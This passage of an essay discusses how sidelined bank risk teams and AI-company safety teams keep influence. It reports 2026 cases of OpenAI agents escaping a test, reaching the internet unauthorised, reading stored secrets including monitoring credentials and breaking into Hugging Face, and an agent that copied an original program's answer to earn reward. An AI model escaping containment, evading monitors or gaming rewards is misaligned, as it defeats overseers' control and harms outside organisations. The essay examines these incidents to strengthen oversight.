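In the same month that KPMG presented those findings, Angela Smith, then still HBOS's head of financial and operational risk, gave the FSA a broader warning. She said senior managers gave little priority to improving risk management in the businesses, and that the board had chosen to keep resources short. The FSA's staff noted that Smith had been a candidate for Dawson's job, which might explain her negative tone. They mentioned her concerns in a later briefing but did no significant follow-up. The FCA and PRA concluded that, in retrospect, her warning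 should have made the FSA's staff question how far they could rely on the bank's controls.

The SEC knew that Lehman was well over its own limit but asked only whether staff had reported the breach to the right people inside the bank. SEC officials told the examiner that they didn't think it was their role to replace management's judgment with their own.

The SEC and the FSA were both reluctant to argue about whether a bank was taking too much risk. The evidence against Ranbaxy, however, concerned false records, which broke the law whatever anyone thought of the risk. An employee who goes to a regulator should therefore lead with a broken rule or a false statement, if there is one. Lehman staff could have pointed out that their function reported to a business head, against the federal rule, and that the bank had falsely assured the SEC that the firm-wide limit "could not be exceeded under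 any circumstances". HBOS staff had less to point to, because the FSA's rules didn't say what skills a compliance chief needed.

People who speak up can suffer badly for it. In 2009, more than four years after losing his job, Moore wrote that he was still "toxic waste" for having spoken up. We can't tell from two famous cases how often this happens, since people who report a problem and keep their jobs rarely make the news. But anyone considering speaking up should see an employment lawyer before copying documents, and again before signing a settlement. HBOS's settlement kept Moore's story from the public until after the bank had collapsed, though the FSA had known it all along.

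### Resigning

A resignation can be a strong signal, but only if other people know the reason for it. George Mitchell, who ran HBOS's corporate division, told investigators that he resigned because he thought Hornby lacked the experience to run a major bank, and that he had told the chairman so. The investigators found no record from the time of any such conversation. His resignation would have looked like an ordinary departure to everyone else. A two-sentence letter to the chairman explaining his reason would have left a written record of his objection.

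Leaving also gives the job to someone else. The FSA told Crosby that Smith's departure could significantly weaken the central risk team. Dawson took over Smith's four direct reports, so a specialist's work passed to someone with no background in it. A person about to resign should ask who is likely to get the job, and whether a regulator or director would pay attention to the vacancy. If the successor is likely to be weaker and neither would pay attention, resigning mostly helps the person who resigns. That can still be a good enough reason, particularly if staying would mean signing something false.

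### Staying to limit the damage

A sidelined function usually keeps some influence in part of the company. HBOS's Group Risk could still challenge the retail division, which may have protected some customers and saved some money. Staff who stay can also keep records, train younger colleagues, and have proposals ready in case an accident makes executives listen.

Staff in a sidelined function can also investigate risks, but this helps only if the results reach somebody. Lehman's experimental stress tests were the most important risk analysis the bank did in 2008, and its staff never showed them to senior management. The tests came late, because the bank had already bought the assets. But the first results were ready at the end of June, about eleven weeks before the bankruptcy, and senior managers ought at least to have seen them.

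The main argument against staying is that a respected risk department makes a company look safer than it is. Lehman had about 450 risk staff by 2008, and the industry widely regarded them as among the best. Credit rating agencies relied on what Lehman told them about its risk limits when they gave it good ratings. In December 2004 the FSA, which already knew that Moore was leaving, cut HBOS's required capital ratio from 9.5% to 9%, citing its confidence in the "calibre and expertise" of the risk and audit teams.

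A safety chief whose function has been sidelined can make the company more dangerous by staying. Suppose the chief wins two serious arguments a year that a more compliant successor would lose, but the chief's good reputation persuades a regulator to skip an inspection that would have found three equally serious problems. Nobody can measure these effects precisely, but the chief can at least ask who outside the company relies on the function, and for what.

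Staff can reduce this harm by refusing to vouch for controls that don't work. In August 2007 Lehman's risk department drafted a presentation for the rating agency Standard & Poor's, under Antoncic's name, which described "a zero tolerance level for ignoring limits". By then Lehman had exceeded its deal limit about 30 times. The agency may have seen a different version. Someone on the team could have asked to replace the sentence with the number of breaches that year. If executives had refused, the staff would have learned that their job was to reassure outsiders.

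Someone in a sidelined function is also wise to decide in advance what would make them leave, because each new concession looks small next to the ones already made. A risk chief might write down that they will resign if they aren't back in the planning meetings by June, or if anyone asks them to sign a statement they know is false. They could give the note to a friend outside the company who will ask about it in June.

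## What carries over to safety teams in AI companies

Some safety staff in AI companies start with roughly as little influence as a bank risk department has after being sidelined. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris imagines a company building very capable AI in which about ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment, the danger that an AI system will pursue aims its developers didn't intend. The company talks about AI risk in general, but it is in a great hurry and doesn't take misalignment seriously.

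The ten have some freedom, because people in this company can mostly do what they are willing to do themselves. But they have little influence, and they keep their jobs mainly because leaving them alone is easier than firing them. Their measures have to use few resources and be very easy for colleagues to comply with, since the company will drop anything that makes someone else's work harder. Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks ten thoughtful people could still reduce the danger substantially, and that outside researchers could help by developing methods for them to use.

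### Can a useful safeguard burden nobody?

One commenter on the post, with experience at Google, objected that almost any useful work makes someone else's job harder, since even finding out how a system works means interrupting the people who run it. Another commenter added that staff in a hurried company treat a barely working system as finished, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

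The replies narrowed the disagreement a little. One person replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most. The first commenter accepted that the ten could probably check records of how staff use the company's models, especially if the checks also produced something the company wanted. Somebody else suggested safeguards that improve the product, such as catching users who trick a model into breaking its rules.

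The commenters also argued about computing power, which AI researchers need for most experiments. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten controlling 3% of the company's supply. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, an equal split would give the ten 1%. The commenter who had talked Shlegeris into the higher figure argued that some of the team's projects would be easy to justify on other grounds. The commenter with experience at Google expected about 0.3%, because the company would value the team's work less than other researchers', but thought that was enough to do something useful. At a company that spends $20 billion a year on computing, 3% is $600 million and 0.3% is $60 million.

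Both sides agreed that the result depends on who the ten are. One reply said that at least some of them would need political skill that few AI safety researchers have.

### What ethics staff said about launches

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Most were current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were generally friendly to the ethics staff, but often consulted them only after training a model, when changing it could delay the launch. Some ethics staff stopped saying "fairness" and offered to help make a better product, much as corporate ethics officers had switched to talking about integrity.

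The companies judged people on measures such as revenue and monthly users. An intern at one company had to find evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, and never saw any strong enough. The intern's team had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee, Dave, left a company because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and saw no protection for himself if he spoke up.

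The researchers also interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said a small team couldn't audit every product, and that the company was so well managed that ethical problems rarely surfaced. Academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

These accounts have the usual weakness of interviews, and many of the roughly 150 people the researchers contacted declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The interviewees worked mostly on fairness, at companies with about 6,000 employees or more. Staff who worry about catastrophes at a smaller company may have more freedom, but they probably face much the same pressure from launch dates.

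### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. A commenter on Shlegeris's post says the company later took back the promise, and that 3% of a company's computing power would probably be more than the total amount promised.

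The comparison is plausible because AI companies' computing grows so fast. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing when it promised 20 of them, used 100 in the first year and doubled its use every year. It would use 1,500 units over four years, and the promised 20 would be 1.3% of the total. A safety team should therefore ask for a share of computing that grows with the company's total. Credit Suisse made a similar mistake when it fixed Archegos's deposit in dollars while Archegos's position grew.

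Several safety staff left OpenAI in 2024. One commenter counted around six who publicly criticized the company's attitude to risk when they left. Others disputed how many had left in protest. A former employee wrote that distrust of OpenAI's leaders had been a significant reason for leaving, but bad safety policies had not. The former employee also said that many of the policies safety staff had pushed for, including some the former employee had proposed, were valuable mostly as signals. If that is right, executives had some reason to resist those policies.

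### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a passage in which the employees say that no additional security protocols followed.

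| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm, and the staff on duty decide that the test needn't stop |
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI slows model development and announces closer monitoring |
| Late September | OpenAI reports another escape and pauses training of its latest models |
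| November 18 | OpenAI says it now monitors every internal use of a model that involves tools |

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) draws on OpenAI's technical report for the events up to July. In that report, the company concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The later events come from Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), *Media Monitor* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

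OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has channels for reporting them. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the known escapes came from one cluster of tests in May and June, under flawed procedures that the company has since dropped. But on the day of that interview, OpenAI reported another escape, the first since it took preventive measures.

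The case supports the commenters who doubted that safeguards could be useful without burdening anyone. Better monitoring of tests is a modest request, yet executives still put the release date first. After the break-in, OpenAI accepted far larger burdens, so a proposal that had no chance in the spring could have passed in August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, and Chen said OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing from training towards safety.

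Google, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, have disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during testing. These disclosures are weak evidence of how much influence safety staff have at Google, Meta or Anthropic. In early 2025, an outsider replying to Shlegeris's post made an exception for Anthropic because they thought many people there would try to put reasonable safeguards in place. Anthropic has since reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without authorization.

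### An approval step before the first test

An AI model can do harm while it is still being tested, unlike a batch of tablets held in quarantine. Sabin reports that a research model OpenAI used only internally was the main cause of the Hugging Face break-in, so an approval step at release would have come too late. An AI safety team should try to get its approval step placed earlier, when a model first receives software tools or a network connection, or when ordinary staff start using it.

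A company that changes its models every few weeks won't wait for a long review of each version, so its safety team could approve a standard test setup once and let researchers use it freely. Only tests that need something different, such as internet access, would need review. This is a form of the selective policy that suits security teams without legal backing.

The default also matters during a test. On June 27 the alarm worked, but the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. The company could pause tests automatically when an alarm goes off and require a senior person to restart them. If there are 20 alarms a month and each pause wastes $30,000 of computing, the pauses cost $7.2 million a year. If an escape costs the company $50 million, automatic pauses pay for themselves by preventing one about every seven years. They would still annoy researchers, so the team would need to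 keep reducing false alarms.

The reviewers also need evidence that can't be altered by the model. At Ranbaxy, people falsified the records but couldn't falsify the tablets themselves. OpenAI's agents got into the company's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A safety team should therefore keep its records on machines that no model under test can reach, and check that they are unreachable as carefully as it checks the model.

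Safety teams in AI companies lack one condition for influence, a law like the one that backs a drug maker's quality unit. An AI company that bypasses its safety team is mostly breaking its own policy, which an executive with a late release can change.

### Routine work that costs other people computing

A ready-made test setup would also be a secure default. If it saves each research group a few days of work, researchers have a reason to use it, and the safety team learns who is testing what. The health physicists in Huising's study similarly learned about laboratories by collecting their waste. Some of the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had tried to make their fairness tools as easy to use as possible.

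Monitoring a model is harder to offer as a favor than a template for a security check, because the template saves programmers time while monitoring uses computing power that researchers want for their own experiments. An AI safety team often can't give colleagues more than it takes from them. It can recover some goodwill by sharing useful findings from the monitoring records, for example where an agent wasted time or failed because a tool was broken.

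A company may also keep projects secret from most of its staff. A commenter on Shlegeris's post pointed out that the safety team would then have to ask each group doing risky work to audit itself. In an extreme case, a small trusted group could build the most powerful system while the safety team looked after the products everyone knew about. Counting how many of the ten largest launches the team saw beforehand would not reveal such a system. The team should instead count training runs and internal tests, and get the number from whoever allocates computing power.

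### Engineers with their own reasons to help

OpenAI's investigation found that its training may have encouraged the bad behavior. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to get at the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success. An engineer who cares nothing about misalignment should still want to fix this, because the model has learned to cheat and its score is wrong. The bioscience laboratory had the same kind of motive for following safety rules most strictly when a hazard could also ruin experiments. Training engineers are probably a safety team's best allies on this problem, but they are less likely to help with a danger that doesn't affect the model's performance.

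The information-security department is another natural ally, since an AI agent that escapes its test environment does much of what a human intruder does. Customers and insurers can help with harms they can see and price, but they are less useful for a catastrophe that would mostly harm people with no contract with the company.

Alliances also take time to build, and frequent reorganisations can undo them. The physicists had worked with the same laboratories for decades. A safety team whose contacts keep changing jobs should put agreements in writing and get to know several people in each group.

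### Accepting a risk that nobody can measure

People could dispute both estimates for the refund service, a 2% likelihood and a $4 million loss, but estimates for an AI catastrophe vary far more. Suppose delaying a model costs $20 million, and everyone agrees that the worst outcome would cost $100 billion. If one expert puts the chance at one in 100,000, the expected loss is $1 million and the company should launch, but if another puts it at one in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the company should wait. There may be no test that could settle which expert is right.

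Aviation has agreed-upon severity classes, but AI has nothing as widely accepted. The nearest equivalent in Shlegeris's post is a standard for very cautious developers, who would keep the chance of their AI escaping in its first year of use below 1%. He doubts that companies will be able to meet it while competing with each other. Even for fairness, when engineers asked ethics staff whether a model had to reach 80% or 85%, there was often no clear answer.

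A written risk acceptance can still help if it names an observation that would change the decision. The manager who approves a test could sign a form saying that the test stops if a model reaches the internet without permission. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can agree on that condition. OpenAI staff saw agents do this about a month before the June alarm, and a signed condition would have made it harder to carry on. The form should lapse whenever the model changes or gets new tools, because the model may be replaced before a 90-day expiry date.

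The manager who signs the form also can't answer for the full loss. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so a calculation that counts only the company's losses will leave out most of the harm from a large enough catastrophe. The form should list harm to outsiders separately, and the board should decide in advance how much of that harm would require the directors to make the decision.

Companies can also move their own limits. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Lehman changed its limits when it wanted to exceed them, and the timing of OpenAI's rewrite looks similar. But OpenAI was adding expensive monitoring at the same time, so the new rules may be stricter overall. It could show this by publishing the old and new requirements for Astra side by side.

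### The boss who allocates the computers

According to a Chinese summary of a Times article (Yang, 2026), current OpenAI employees told the Times that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey make many of the company's daily security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman isn't deeply involved. Security therefore has a senior executive's attention, but a safety team there would still need to know who can overrule Brockman and Stuckey, and whether its members can reach that person before a release.

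An AI safety team needs computing as well as salaries, and whoever allocates the computing can sideline the team without dismissing anyone. The 5% to 10% of computing that OpenAI moved came out of training, and Chen oversees the research teams that presumably want it back. It would be sensible to require a board committee's approval before anyone cuts the safety team's share.

The missing condition is an outside supervisor who checks whether the reporting line works. Examiners told Silicon Valley Bank's directors in writing that the directors weren't meeting privately with their chief risk officer. US AI companies have no comparable federal supervisor. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump opposes new federal legislation, that Congress is at an impasse, and that state legislatures have concentrated on narrower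 subjects such as chatbots. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in, and the company faces a class-action lawsuit, but both came after the damage, so they do little for an employee who wants to stop a test today.

### Incidents, and the one that may come without warning

Safety staff at other AI companies could have used the Hugging Face break-in the way a security chief uses a break-in at a competitor. At OpenAI, some of the gains are easier to reverse than others. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the new safeguards, says OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and then restarted many of the less risky runs. The monitoring system, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, should last longer because someone would have to remove it. But it uses computing power, which makes it an obvious target for cuts when the company next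 runs short.

Aviation and banking became safer partly by investigating disasters and making changes afterward. That would be impossible after an existential catastrophe, because too few people and institutions would survive. Anthropic warns in its investor prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

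A record with no incidents is even weaker evidence of safety for AI catastrophes than for ordinary accidents. Ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% likely if the yearly chance is 1%, and 99% likely if it is 0.1%.

Safety teams therefore have to learn from smaller incidents, which may resemble the catastrophe only loosely. A model that could cause the worst harm might also be better at hiding what it is doing, so the incidents that staff notice would come mostly from less dangerous models. Other harms could grow gradually, with plenty of warning, and AI companies could then learn the way airlines did. Nobody knows which pattern to expect. A team can prepare for both by treating near misses like accidents and agreeing beforehand which ones will pause work.

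### What the White House accord gives a safety team

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models during training and use, an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three layers.

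The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates the companies accepted in December.

| Commitment | Date | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Whether the team can stop a test or a release |
| Hire an outside auditor | December 31, 2026 | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
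| Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | How strict the controls will be |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | January 31, 2027 | What happens if the company breaks them |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | January 31, 2027 | How often the committee meets after that |

Under these terms, the internal team would have been responsible for checking the two OpenAI employees' complaint, because it has to confirm that monitoring works as intended. The team could also have reported the problem to directors. But the accord doesn't require executives to act on a report, and the published terms don't protect whoever writes it. The accord is voluntary and has no announced means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

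The outside auditor could give a safety team findings that management didn't write. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define independence or include rules for handling conflicts of interest, so a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or keep the largest risks out of the audit. Desai's company sells such audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the accord does have this gap. An audit can also have little effect. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said their clients hadn't carried out some of their recommendations.

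A safety team's best opportunity is probably the set of internal standards due by January 31, since each company still has to decide what its own will contain. The team could add an approval step before risky tests, automatic pauses after alarms, a fixed share of computing, and the right to call the board committee's chair directly. Executives who have just promised the White House minimum standards will find these harder to refuse than they would have in the spring. The company can still rewrite the standards later, so the team should ask it to publish them and to require the committee's approval for any change. A company that publishes a standard and then ignores it may also be misleading its investors, which employees could report to a regulator.
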